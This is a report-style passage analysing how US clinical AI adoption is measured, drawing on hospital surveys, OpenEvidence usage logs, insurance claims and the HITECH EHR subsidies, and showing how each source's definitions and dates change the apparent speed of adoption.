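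Several things could have lowered the marketplace count. It covers only products from outside companies listed in that marketplace, so it misses anything a hospital built itself or bought elsewhere. It stops in June, while the AHA collected answers until October. Its list of 6,561 hospitals enrolled in Medicare is also much broader than the AHA's 4,376 general hospitals. The AHA figure, in turn, could be too high, because respondents may have ticked "ambient documentation" for a small trial or for older dictation software. It is unclear which figure is closer to actual use, so the 2025 level is uncertain by at least ten points, equal to a third of the rise in generative AI that the AHA recorded over the preceding year.

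Counting entire health systems gives an even higher number. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 43 US health systems in autumn 2024. All reported some activity towards adopting ambient documentation, but only 53% reported a high degree of success with it. In the same year, fewer than a third of hospitals told the AHA they had any generative AI in the EHR. A large organisation nearly always has someone trying a new tool, so the share reporting "any activity" reaches 100% long before most clinicians have the tool. Yang and Graetz add that a sample in which everyone has adopted cannot show who adopts and who doesn't.

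### From the hospital's purchase to the clinician's use

The AHA's questions on AI use are tick-boxes that don't record how many clinicians use a tool or for how many patients. The closest thing to a measure of intensity is the number of different uses, which averaged 9.4 out of 16 among hospitals with at least one. This number describes breadth, since a hospital running nine small pilots could tick nine boxes.

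A health system with ten hospitals and 5,000 clinicians might buy 250 licences for an ambient tool. The marketplace count would record ten adopting hospitals, and all ten could also have answered yes to the AHA's 2024 question, which asked about the "hospital or health system". Yet only 5% of the clinicians would have the software, and some of them would try it once and return to typing. Hospitals often start with a small share of their clinicians because licences cost money and the IT department can train only so many people at a time. Even a full rollout leaves out some staff, such as pathologists, who have little use for a tool that turns conversations into notes.

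Hospital counts can also understate how many clinicians work where a technology is in place. Half of the hospitals in the AHA's weighted sample have fewer than 100 beds, and about one in eight has more than 400. Each counts as one hospital, though the large ones employ many more people. In 2024, according to Everson and colleagues, 42% of large hospitals had generative AI in the EHR, compared with 27% of small ones. The share of hospital clinicians who worked somewhere with the technology was therefore probably higher than the 31.5% of hospitals that had it, even if the share who used it was well below that.

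Figures from inside a single organisation are more informative, but few exist. The Permanente Medical Group in California switched on an ambient scribe for about 10,000 physicians and staff in late 2023. In the first ten weeks, 3,442 physicians used it in 303,266 patient encounters, according to Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2024) in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation*. A count of adopting organisations would have shown complete adoption on the first day. After ten weeks, only about a third of the people with access had used the scribe, and the average user had recorded 88 encounters, or about nine a week. Many doctors see more patients than that in a day. Some users had started late in the period, so the average understates how much established users relied on the tool, but most people with access were still not using it routinely.

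Dividing the AMA's 28% by the AHA's 73% gives only a crude national estimate, that about four in ten physicians with access to an ambient tool were using one. The AMA's category covers more than ambient tools, which inflates the estimate. Many physicians also work in practices that hospital surveys don't cover, which could bias it in either direction. Zhang found a higher rate in Canada, where 68% of family doctors who had a scribe used it frequently, perhaps because those doctors were more likely to have chosen the tool themselves.

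Even clinicians who find their own AI tools may use them only occasionally. Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who care for hospital inpatients. Two-thirds used AI without institutional oversight, but most respondents used it in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters. A forecast of how many of these doctors use AI would therefore differ greatly from a forecast of the share of their care that involves it.

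### OpenEvidence's usage logs

Usage logs come closest to observing clinicians directly. In the first large study of such logs, published in JAMA in October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed records from OpenEvidence, a free question-answering tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the records ran from January 2024 to June 2026 and held roughly 271 million questions from 952,008 verified US clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians. Over that period the number of monthly active users, meaning clinicians who used the tool at least once in a given month, rose from 355 to 703,265.

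That is growth of almost 2,000-fold, but the multiple mostly reflects how few people used the product at the start, so the final level is more useful. Of the 952,008 clinicians who had ever used the tool, 703,265 used it in the last month and about a quarter did not. A survey asking about "ever" using the tool would have given a figure 35% higher than one asking about the past month. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a French-language summary for Swiss doctors, adds that 90% of users return from one month to the next. So most people who start using it continue, which surveys of clinicians can rarely establish.

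OpenEvidence's press statements help fill in the middle of the curve. The company counted about 358,000 consultations in July 2024. It later reported about 3 million a month for the end of 2024 and 18 million for December 2025, and told NBC News that there were almost 27 million in April 2026. These figures look sound, since drawing straight lines between them gives a total of roughly 290 million by June 2026, close to the 271 million questions in the JAMA study.

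OpenEvidence consultations have been taking longer to double, so their growth is not exponential in the strict sense of having a constant doubling time, although Jena uses that word for the platform's growth in an NBC News report excerpted by beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Consultations doubled in less than two months in the second half of 2024 and in four to five months during 2025, and in early 2026 they were growing at a rate that would double them in seven months. The number added each month was still rising, from an average of 1.25 million in 2025 to 2.25 million in early 2026. Doubling times lengthen and monthly additions rise in the lower half of an S-curve, so use of OpenEvidence had not clearly reached its steepest point by April 2026, although the number of questions can keep growing after the number of users has stopped.

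#### How many of the users are doctors?

In the same NBC report, OpenEvidence's representatives said that almost two-thirds of US physicians, or roughly 650,000 doctors, actively used the product. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* repeated the figure as 65%, up from 50% seven months earlier.

The JAMA study contradicts the company's figure of 650,000 active physicians. It found only 556,200 who had used the platform at any time in two and a half years, and the number active in a single month must be smaller. Physicians made up 58% of the clinicians in the study. If they were also 58% of the monthly active users, about 410,000 of them used the tool in June 2026. The company's figures imply a total of about one million US doctors. On that base, 56% had ever used the tool and about 41% used it in June 2026, compared with the company's 65%. The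 41% is close to the 39% of physicians who told the AMA in early 2026 that they used AI to summarise research and standards of care.

The most likely explanation is that the company described all its clinicians as doctors. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the study's users include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians. Including them brings the monthly total to 703,265 in June, and a figure near 650,000 would be about right for April. The company's publicity is imprecise about this distinction. Its funding announcement credits December's 18 million consultations to "verified physicians", while Pulse 2.0, reporting the same announcement, credits them to doctors and other healthcare professionals. The researchers may instead have dropped physicians whose accounts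 they could not match to other records. They would have had to drop at least 94,000 doctors, and many more if some registered doctors were inactive in April.

A second company claim is weaker. OpenEvidence stated that more than 40% of US physicians use its search engine daily, on average. That would be 400,000 doctors a day, nearly as many as were estimated to use it in a whole month in mid-2026. Almost every physician who opened the tool in a month would have to open it every day, weekends included. The consultation figures suggest less frequent use. The 27 million consultations in April average about two per working day for each of roughly 650,000 users, and heavy users probably account for a large part of the total.

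#### What the logs add and what they miss

The logs also suggest that doctors use AI for clinical decisions more than surveys have found. Diagnosis made up only 13.9% of questions, which fits the surveys, but Harvard Medical School reports that 51.9% of questions concerned clinical decision-making, mostly treatment and management. Doctors may report many of these questions as research summaries. If so, surveys that ask about diagnosis understate how much doctors use AI in decisions about care.

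Use varies widely by age. Nonalgorithmic reports a use ratio of 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation, meaning that their share of use was about two and a half times their share of the workforce. The ratio for residents and fellows was 1.84. Data from these two groups alone cannot establish a national ceiling for adoption. If older physicians never adopt the tool, adoption could level off early and then rise slowly for decades as they retire.

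Each log covers only one product. A doctor who moves from ChatGPT to OpenEvidence appears as a new user, despite having adopted AI earlier, and a doctor who uses only a rival product never appears. Adding up several companies' logs would not solve this, because many doctors use more than one tool and would be counted more than once. Logs also record questions but not their purpose, so a resident studying for an exam looks much like one treating a patient.

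The study has considerable ties to OpenEvidence. Three of its authors work for the company, which also holds the raw data. The JAMA Network licenses content to the platform from 13 journals, including JAMA itself, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. But researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal money, and its physician count is lower than the one the company gave the press. A company has little reason to let its employees publish a number that undercuts its marketing unless the number is right. The ties are more likely to affect which questions went unstudied, such as whether the platform's answers were correct.

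### Insurance claims

Doctors' bills to insurers carry a code for each procedure, and a few AI products have their own codes. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues searched for those codes in 11 billion US claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only two kinds of device had passed 10,000 claims: those that assess coronary artery disease, such as HeartFlow, and those that check for diabetic eye disease, such as IDx-DR. Use was much more common in metropolitan areas, richer areas and areas with an academic medical centre. The researchers judged adoption of AI devices to be at a very early stage.

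Unlike the other measures here, a claim records a single use on a single patient, so a series of claims measures depth of use directly. A hospital that buys a device but never uses it adds nothing to the count. For a product that insurers pay for, claims divided by the number of eligible patients would give a better diffusion curve than any survey.

For AI in general, however, claims miss nearly all use. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by the time of the study, but most had no billing code, so the bill for a scan looks the same with or without AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. The last claims date from two years earlier and cover only a handful of devices. Some of the difference must be growth, but growth alone could not plausibly explain it. Most of it arises because the hospital figure counts hospitals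 that run any such software, while claims count only patients for whom somebody sent a bill.

New billing codes can also make adoption appear to start later than it did. Doctors may use a device for years before it has a code, but claims will show adoption beginning in the month the code took effect. Clinics may not bother to submit a code that pays poorly, in which case claims undercount use. Claims can therefore jump after a change in payment rules even if the software examines no more patients than before. Ambient documentation and question-answering tools, the two kinds of clinical AI now growing fastest, do not appear in claims as procedures of their own. At most, they could affect claims indirectly, if software that suggests billing codes leads doctors to bill for more.

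## Separating subsidies from demand

Payment rules can change adoption itself, as well as the records of it. The usual comparison for clinical AI is the EHR, which the US government spent tens of billions of dollars to spread. Between 2010 and 2015, the share of hospitals with a basic EHR rose from 16% to 84%. A forecaster who expects AI to follow that curve assumes either that the money made no difference or that AI has equally strong support.

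### What HITECH paid for

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) became law in February 2009 as part of an economic stimulus package. From 2011 it offered incentive payments for electronic health records through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. By May 2018 the two programmes had paid out $38.2 billion, including $21.7 billion to hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *EHR Incentive Program Status Report May 2018* (2018).

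A doctor could collect up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, according to *EHR Incentives & Certification*, a federal web page from the time. The Medicaid option generally required that at least 30% of the doctor's patients be on Medicaid.

Hospitals received subsidies for electronic medical records that depended on their size and their patients. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes the formula. Medicare started from $2 million, added $200 for each patient discharged beyond roughly the first 1,150, up to a cap, and multiplied the total by Medicare's share of the hospital's inpatient days. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of 45% would get about $1.7 million in its first year. Payments then fell to 75%, 50% and 25% of that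 amount, for a total of about $4.2 million. Medicaid used a similar formula, and most hospitals collected from both.

To qualify, a hospital or doctor had to show "meaningful use" of a certified EHR for 90 days in the first year and for the full year after that. The standard was a list of tasks. Hospitals, for example, had to enter drug orders electronically for more than 30% of patients taking medication. Doctors had to meet 15 core objectives in the first stage, and the requirements increased in later stages, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, a study of the law's effect on investment.

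Medicaid was more lenient, paying in the first year for just adopting, implementing or upgrading a certified system. The figures in CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicaid Incentive Payments* (2018) add up to $7.2 billion for that first step, out of $13.1 billion in Medicaid incentives paid by September 2018. More than half of the money went to hospitals and clinicians who had not yet shown that they used the system.

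Penalties came later and applied only to Medicare. From October 2014, hospitals that were not meaningful users lost a quarter of the annual increase in their Medicare rates, and the cut grew in later years. Doctors lost 1% of their Medicare fees in 2015, 2% in 2016 and 3% from 2017. National Law Review's *CMS Estimates that Medicare EHR Incentive Program Will Penalize Hundreds of Thousands* estimated that the first cut would affect about 256,000 clinicians. Few hospitals still fell short of meaningful use by then. Health Data Management's *CMS Details Penalties for EPs Who Can’t Achieve MU* reported that penalties affected about 30% of eligible clinicians but only 5% of hospitals.

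### The federal adoption series

Federal statisticians have used three definitions of an EHR. "Any EHR" means a record system that is at least partly electronic and does more than billing. A "basic EHR" has a fixed list of functions, such as clinical notes, medication lists, drug orders and test results. A "certified EHR" meets the government's technical standards.

The hospital figures below up to 2015 come from ASTP's brief *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). Those for doctors come from ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption*. ASTP is the later name of ONC, the federal health IT office. The last row uses the office's June 2026 updates.

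| Year | Hospitals: basic EHR | Hospitals: possess certified EHR | Office doctors: any EHR | Office doctors: basic EHR | Office doctors: certified EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | – | 42% | 17% | – |
| 2009 | 12% | – | 48% | 22% | – |
| 2010 | 16% | – | 51% | 28% | – |
| 2011 | 28% | 72% | 57% | 34% | – |
| 2012 | 44% | 85% | 72% | 40% | – |
| 2013 | 59% | 94% | 78% | 48% | – |
| 2014 | 76% | 97% | 83% | 51% | 74% |
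| 2015 | 84% | 96% | 87% | 54% | 78% |
| 2024 | – | over 99% | 95% | – | 91% |

Anyone fitting an adoption curve should use one EHR measure throughout. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, a widely used summary, switches from basic to certified EHRs in 2014. As a result, its hospital series jumps from 59% to 97% in a single year, although basic EHR adoption rose by only 16 points. Its series for doctors jumps from 48% to 74%, although basic EHR adoption rose by only about 2 points. The page also describes hospital adoption as rising from 28% in 2011 to 96% in 2021, but 72% of hospitals already had certified EHRs in 2011.

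The updated version, ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026), still combines the two measures for doctors. Its figures rise from 51% in 2014 to 77% in 2016, although 74% of doctors already had a certified EHR in 2014.

### How much of the growth did HITECH cause?

HITECH excluded some hospitals from its subsidies, which gave researchers a comparison group. General hospitals could collect subsidies from Medicare and Medicaid, while children's and cancer hospitals could collect them only from Medicaid. Psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals could collect from neither program (American Hospital Association, 2016).

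Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* describes a 2017 study in which Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha applied this split to 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals. They used data from the AHA's survey to compare yearly growth in adoption before and after the payments began.

| Percentage points gained per year | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
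| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

The yearly gain in the share of hospitals with an EHR rose by 11.0 percentage points among hospitals offered HITECH payments and by 3.2 points among the others. The difference, about 8 points a year, is the estimated effect of HITECH. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) calls the yearly gains "annual adoption rates", which a reader could mistake for the share itself.

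On this estimate, without the payments, adoption among eligible hospitals would have risen about 6 percentage points a year instead of 14. It would have grown from 16% in 2010 to about 47% in 2015, instead of 84%.

#### The ineligible hospitals were different

A psychiatric hospital orders fewer scans and laboratory tests than a general one, so it may have less use for an EHR. Adoption among ineligible hospitals was low from the beginning (Wolf, Harvell and Jha, 2012, *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*). A lower starting level does not by itself invalidate the comparison, which requires only that, without HITECH, adoption would have sped up by the same number of percentage points in eligible and ineligible hospitals.

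The S-curve makes that assumption doubtful. Eligible hospitals were approaching the steep part of their curve in 2010, so adoption would have sped up more among them than among ineligible hospitals even without payments. Between 2008 and 2010, the odds that an eligible hospital had a basic EHR grew by about a third each year. At that rate, 44% would have had one in 2015, a gain of nearly 6 points a year instead of the earlier 3. The S-curve alone accounts for a speed-up of about 2.6 points a year. Adler-Milstein and Jha had already subtracted 3.2 based on the comparison group, so the objection is right in principle but barely changes their estimate.

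Children's hospitals provide another check on the effect of subsidies, because they could collect them only from Medicaid. ASTP reports that between 2008 and 2015 basic EHR adoption rose from 12% to 84% in general hospitals, from 10% to 55% in children's hospitals and from 7% to 15% in psychiatric hospitals. Adoption rose most in the hospitals that could collect the most money. Children's hospitals differ from general hospitals in other ways too, but less than psychiatric hospitals do.

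HITECH could also have affected hospitals that it did not pay. Vendors improved their products for the subsidised market, which may have helped ineligible hospitals and made the estimated effect too small. But vendors busy with subsidised customers may also have raised prices for other hospitals or neglected them, which would make the estimate too large.

#### Growth had already begun

Critics of HITECH argued that hospitals would have bought EHRs anyway. Adler-Milstein and Jha partly agreed, saying that EHRs were probably in hospitals' long-term plans but that HITECH made them a priority (AJMC, *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals*, 2017). Adler-Milstein also pointed out that for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly, as one would expect if the lack of a financial return had been holding hospitals back.

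Dranove and colleagues tested the critics' argument without using ineligible hospitals. The formula offered some hospitals larger payments than others, so they could check whether those hospitals adopted sooner. They studied 854 independent hospitals and counted a hospital as an adopter when it signed a contract for electronic ordering or electronic doctors' notes. Adoption trends did not differ with payment size before 2009, but larger payments sped up adoption afterwards.

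Adoption in this group rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimate that without the HITECH payments it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, so the payments brought adoption forward by two years. Hospitals that would have adopted anyway also collected the money. The average adopter received $6.2 million, but only 10 of every 77 adopters in 2011 would not have adopted by then without it, so each extra adoption cost about $48 million.

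A two-year gain sounds much smaller than Adler-Milstein and Jha's 8 points a year. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted, since a contract signed in 2010 might not produce a working EHR until 2012. Dranove and colleagues' data also end in 2011, the first year of payments, and their method misses anything that pushed all hospitals equally, such as the threat of penalties. Two years therefore probably underestimates the law's full effect. If the odds of adoption had kept growing at their 2008–10 rate, basic EHRs would have reached 84% of hospitals in about 2021 or 2022, some six years later than they did. That calculation rests on three data points, two of them from after the law had passed. A reasonable range for the acceleration is two to six years.

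#### Doctors' offices

The law's effect is much harder to see among office doctors. The share with any EHR doubled from 21% in 2004 to 42% in 2008, before HITECH passed. If the odds had kept growing at that pace, 81% would have had one by 2015, compared with the actual figure of 87%. For basic EHRs, the same calculation using growth from 2006 to 2008 gives 58%, compared with an actual 54%.

These projections assume a ceiling of 100%, and growth might have slowed sooner without the payments. Even so, adoption among office doctors did not surge as it did among hospitals. The one large jump, from 57% with any EHR in 2011 to 72% in 2012, came in the first full year of payments, but the government also switched to a different survey that year. Office doctors are therefore a better starting point for a forecaster who wants an EHR curve less affected by subsidies.

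### What a subsidy does to a diffusion curve

The simplest effect of a subsidy is to make adoption happen earlier. The adoption curve is steeper while the subsidy lasts and flatter afterwards, because some buyers who would have bought in the next few years have already done so. A forecaster who measures speed only during the subsidy years will overestimate how fast the technology would spread without a subsidy.

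A subsidy can also raise the ceiling on adoption by bringing in users who would never have paid the full price. When HITECH passed, the Congressional Budget Office expected it to raise hospital adoption in 2019 from about 45% to 70%, according to the Congressional Research Service. A higher ceiling is hard to distinguish from earlier adoption, because both put the curve above where it would have been. They can be told apart only after the unsubsidised group has had time to catch up. Psychiatric hospitals, which were unsubsidised, were at 15% in 2015, and that could be either an early point on a slow curve or close to their ceiling.

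The end of EHR subsidies did not show whether hospitals would have adopted the systems without financial support. The share of hospitals with a certified EHR stayed at 96% from 2015 to 2021, while most of the subsidy payments were running out. By then hospitals had trained their staff and moved their records, so going back to paper would have been expensive, and Medicare still penalised those that did. A technology that is easier to abandon could lose many more users when its subsidy ends.

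Finally, a subsidy can lead hospitals to acquire technology without using it. In 2011, 72% of hospitals possessed a certified EHR, but only 28% had a basic EHR in operation. Possession means that a hospital has a legal agreement with a vendor and "is not equivalent to adoption", according to an ONC brief. Some of the gap exists because a basic EHR needs functions that certification does not require, such as viewing scan results. But the gap narrowed from 44 points to 12 by 2015, so much of it was probably due to delays in putting systems into use. The share of hospitals with a basic EHR did not pass 72% until 2014, three years after possession of certified EHRs had reached that level.

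A hospital can have a basic EHR and still use it only shallowly, because each function has to work in just one unit. In 2015, 40% of hospitals had a "comprehensive" EHR, which requires more functions, all working in every unit. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* notes that hospitals also tended to install what the payments required before anything more advanced. Meaningful use was supposed to prevent shallow adoption, but *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that some people saw it as a "check the box" programme, with rules about process and none about patient outcomes.

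### What is pushing clinical AI

No government program has paid American hospitals to adopt AI on the scale of HITECH. Advertisers, software vendors, insurers and health services all promote adoption in other ways, and each kind of AI depends on a different source of support.

**Advertising.** OpenEvidence is free for doctors because advertisers, including drug companies, pay to reach them. In December 2026 the company also began offering every US hospital a free connection to the hospital's EHR (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The advertising subsidy covers the full price for users, a larger share than HITECH covered. Dranove and colleagues estimate that the average hospital without an advanced EHR could expect $5.3 million from HITECH towards a system costing at least $10 million.

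If the advertising stopped, OpenEvidence would have to charge doctors or their employers. Occasional users would probably leave first, so the number of monthly users would fall faster than the number of questions. Many of those who left could switch to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. OpenEvidence's adoption curve is therefore more vulnerable to a loss of advertising than the curve for clinical question-answering as a whole.

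EHR vendors often bundle predictive AI with software the hospital already has. If hospitals had to pay for each model separately, they would probably drop the ones that staff ignore. The share of hospitals with predictive AI could then fall a good deal with little change in patient care.

Cost already seems to have a modest effect on the adoption of ambient documentation, which hospitals usually buy separately. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz estimated adoption at 58% among the quarter of Epic hospitals with the weakest operating margins and 68% among the quarter with the strongest, after adjusting for size, location and other differences.

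Providers don't bill separately for using an ambient tool. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) lists the benefits that buyers use to justify its cost: less burnout, lower staff turnover, more patients seen in the time saved, and fuller notes that support higher bills. Some vendors of AI coding software take a share of the extra revenue, which gives them a reason to make patients look sicker on paper than they are.

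Insurers could remove this incentive by paying less for the more expensive billing codes. Hospitals that had bought ambient tools for the revenue would cancel or limit their licences, while those that had bought them to keep their doctors would have less reason to change. It is unclear which group is larger, but one finding suggests that billing is not the main motive. Yang and Graetz found adoption of 29% at for-profit hospitals, compared with 70% at non-profit ones. For-profit hospitals responded strongly to HITECH's payments, so if ambient tools reliably raised revenue, they should have been among the first to buy. But large chains own many for-profit hospitals, so the low figure may reflect the decisions of only a few companies.

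For a few devices, the insurer pays each time a doctor uses the software. Jain and colleagues report that private insurers pay about 2.8 times as much as public ones for AI screening for diabetic eye disease. The payment for AI analysis of heart scans is two to three times what a patient would pay for an ordinary heart scan.

Use of these devices would fall most if payment ended, because the clinic would bear the full cost of every test. Payment can also lead to use that doesn't benefit patients. Jain and colleagues cite allegations that some companies used AI screening tools to add diagnoses to patients' records without providing any further care. Computer-aided mammography, an earlier kind of imaging software, spread after Medicare began to pay extra for it.

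England's ten-year health plan commits the NHS to introducing ambient documentation in all care settings, as part of a drive to raise efficiency by 2% a year. If the programme ended, doctors who had found their own tools could keep using them. In the Nuffield Trust's 2025 survey, nearly half of the British GPs who used AI relied entirely on tools supplied by their practice. At most, roughly that share of GP users would risk losing their tools, since practices can also pay for them without national support. Hospital doctors have less freedom to choose their own software, so the programme probably matters more to them.

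### When the doctor gains and the clinic does not

A subsidy for using software may do little to deepen its use, because the doctor who uses a tool and the organisation that wants results from it have different incentives. Dranove and colleagues describe this problem for EHRs. The hospital paid for the system, but much of the saving from better care went to insurers, and no single insurer had enough reason to pay for the system.

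In Ercole's model, the same problem arises inside a single clinic, where doctors let ambient software write their notes but do not reorganise their appointments. Even if enough colleagues reorganise for the clinic to see more patients, each doctor receives only part of the gain.

Suppose using the software just for notes saves a doctor three hours a week and takes one hour of extra effort, a net gain of two hours. If the doctor also reorganises, the total saving is two hours and the extra effort is four, a net loss of two. Reorganising therefore leaves the doctor four hours worse off, so a doctor will do it only if their share of the clinic's gain is worth more than that. If the full gain is ten hours per doctor and management returns 30% of it, the doctor gets three hours, which is never enough to justify reorganising. If management returns 60%, the doctor gets six, which is enough once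 enough colleagues have also reorganised.

A bonus for every doctor who uses the software makes both choices more attractive by the same amount, so the four-hour gap doesn't change. The bonus can persuade the last doctors who still type their own notes to use the software, but it gives nobody a reason to reorganise. Ercole predicts that policies built on individual incentives will tend to spread the software everywhere without changing how clinics are organised.

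Distrust of management makes the problem worse. Doctors will not reorganise if they expect management to promise them a share of the time saved and then fill that time with extra appointments. Ercole recommends that health services first make a credible commitment to share the gains, and then concentrate money and support on whole teams. In the model, a team that gets past the tipping point makes later attempts easier, because reorganising takes less effort as the new routine becomes normal. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, and Ercole does not test them on data from real clinics.

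### Has AI spread without incentives?

AI has spread without incentives in the sense that the government has not paid American hospitals and doctors for adopting AI in general. AI has also had no equivalent of meaningful use, with its reporting requirements and penalties. Yang and Graetz mention incentives like those for EHRs as something policymakers could consider.

There is good evidence that clinicians want these tools for their own sake. In Blease and colleagues' surveys, the share of British GPs who had used generative AI doubled in a year. Much of the NHS income of most GP practices depends on the number and needs of their registered patients, so fuller notes earn them little extra. Many of these GPs used ChatGPT, which no health service had promoted to them. In the United States, two-thirds of the hospitalists in Bagla and colleagues' survey used AI without institutional oversight,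 so their employers can hardly have been pushing them to.

But the claim is false if it means that adopters paid the full cost. In the AMA's surveys, doctors' use of AI to summarise research, which free tools can do, has recently grown much faster than their use of it to document visits, which usually requires a paid licence. Price is not the only difference, since doctors can also start using a chatbot without anyone's approval. Still, the figures for question-answering tools measure demand when the tools are free, so they are weak evidence of demand at any other price.

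AI also benefits from government spending on EHRs, because most predictive AI and much ambient documentation runs inside systems that HITECH helped pay for. But on either estimate of HITECH's effect, most hospitals would have had an EHR by the early 2020s anyway. The subsidy therefore probably did not determine whether AI could spread at all, though it may have made the starting conditions for AI more uniform, especially among small hospitals.

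Researchers could measure how incentives affect AI adoption the way they measured HITECH's effect. Insurers pay some organisations for each service and others a fixed sum per patient. Fuller notes can bring in more money when insurers pay per service, unless the fixed sum rises with the severity of recorded illness. If billing drives the adoption of ambient documentation, organisations paid per service should adopt it faster, and the gap should shrink after insurers cut their rates. When a vendor starts charging for a free product, the share of users who stay will show how much of its adoption depended on the price. Until such results exist, a forecast for a free or bundled tool should include a second scenario in which users have to pay.

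## Comparing the speed of clinical AI with past technologies

Generative AI reached most US hospitals without a programme like HITECH, and some writers conclude that no medical technology has spread so fast. In *The Adoption Problem Is Solved*, Beger, head of AI advocacy at the equipment maker GE HealthCare, calls ambient documentation "the fastest clinical technology diffusion on record" and says OpenEvidence spread even faster. Beger relies on two weak figures: the survey in which all 43 health systems reported "any activity" with ambient tools, and OpenEvidence's own count of 650,000 physicians.

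No existing record of adoption speeds can settle whether clinical AI is spreading faster than past medical technologies. Researchers who studied earlier technologies counted doctors, hospitals, prescriptions or operations, and they measured from different starting events. Whether AI appears faster can therefore depend on which comparisons a forecaster chooses.

### Building a fair comparison set

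A clinical AI tool should be compared with past technologies that had the same kind of adopter. A doctor can start prescribing a new drug in an afternoon, while a hospital needs a budget, a contract and a training plan to replace its electronic health record (EHR) software. The faster spread of OpenEvidence compared with EHRs therefore partly reflects how much faster one person can decide than an organisation. Drugs and pocket references are a better comparison for OpenEvidence, and other hospital purchases are a better one for ambient documentation.

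It also helps to compare technologies within one country, because the same machine can spread differently under different payment systems. *The impact of global budget on the diffusion of innovations*, a study of scanners in Taiwan, cites earlier research on the adoption of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in three other countries. Adoption rose linearly in the United States from 1983 to 1993. In Iran it followed an S-curve between 1991 and 1995, and in Korea it sped up in 1999 and then rose linearly until 2004.

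The definition of use also has to match. In the tetracycline study, a doctor became an adopter by writing one prescription. The equivalent for OpenEvidence is asking one question, so the comparable figure is the 56% of US physicians who had ever used it by June 2026, not the roughly 41% who used it that month. Hospital figures are harder to match because a basic EHR needed a fixed list of working functions, whereas a hospital counts as a user of generative AI if someone ticks a box saying it is one.

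The comparison set should also include failed technologies, although they are harder to find. *Nation-scale adoption of new medicines by doctors* (Dunn, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2012) measured how fast 103 drugs spread in Australia, but it covered only drugs that doctors often prescribed, so those that failed to spread are missing. Comparing a new product only with successes will make it look likely to be widely adopted.

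The past failures relevant to a forecast depend on how far the new technology has already spread. For an AI tool still in pilots, the comparison should include products that never got past the pilot stage, such as the diagnostic programs of the 1970s. Ambient documentation is already past that stage in most US hospitals, so the useful failures to compare it with are technologies that spread widely before doctors stopped using them.

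The speed of adoption is a poor guide to whether a technology will succeed. The painkiller rofecoxib reached 95% of its peak use in Australia in 1.75 years, faster than nearly all the other drugs in one study, but its maker later withdrew it over safety concerns. *The evolution of quality in healthcare*, a study of five innovations that include hygiene and antibiotics, also found that rapid spread did not always mean success.

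### Where to start the clock

An adoption time can be decades or a couple of years, depending on the starting date. The table applies different starting dates to the AHA's 2025 hospital figures.

| Level reached in 2025 | Event that starts the clock | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient documentation, 73% of hospitals | Dictation software that could follow continuous speech, 1997 | 28 |
| Ambient documentation, 73% of hospitals | Nuance's first ambient scribe, which relied on human reviewers, 2020 | 5 |
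| Ambient documentation, 73% of hospitals | Scribes that draft the note with a large language model, 2023 | 2 |
| Predictive AI, 69% of hospitals | APACHE, a score for patients in intensive care, 1981 | 44 |
| Predictive AI, 69% of hospitals | Machine-learning models in the EHR, mid-2010s | About 10 |

All five dates are defensible, even 1981. The AHA's questionnaire lists APACHE IV, a later version of the 1981 score, as an example of a predictive model, so a hospital that runs nothing newer can still count as a user of predictive AI.

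Comparisons of adoption speed are distorted when one technology is dated from its early ancestors and another from its latest products. Richwine and colleagues date predictive AI and generative AI in these different ways when they write that hospitals have had predictive tools "for decades in various forms" and attribute the unusual spread of generative AI to its recency. Dated this way, predictive AI took 44 years to spread and ambient documentation took two. If both are dated from an early ancestor, the times are 44 and 28 years. If both are dated from products like today's, they are about ten years and two to five. Ambient documentation spread faster in every case, but by a factor of 1.6 to 5 when both technologies are dated the same way, rather than 22.

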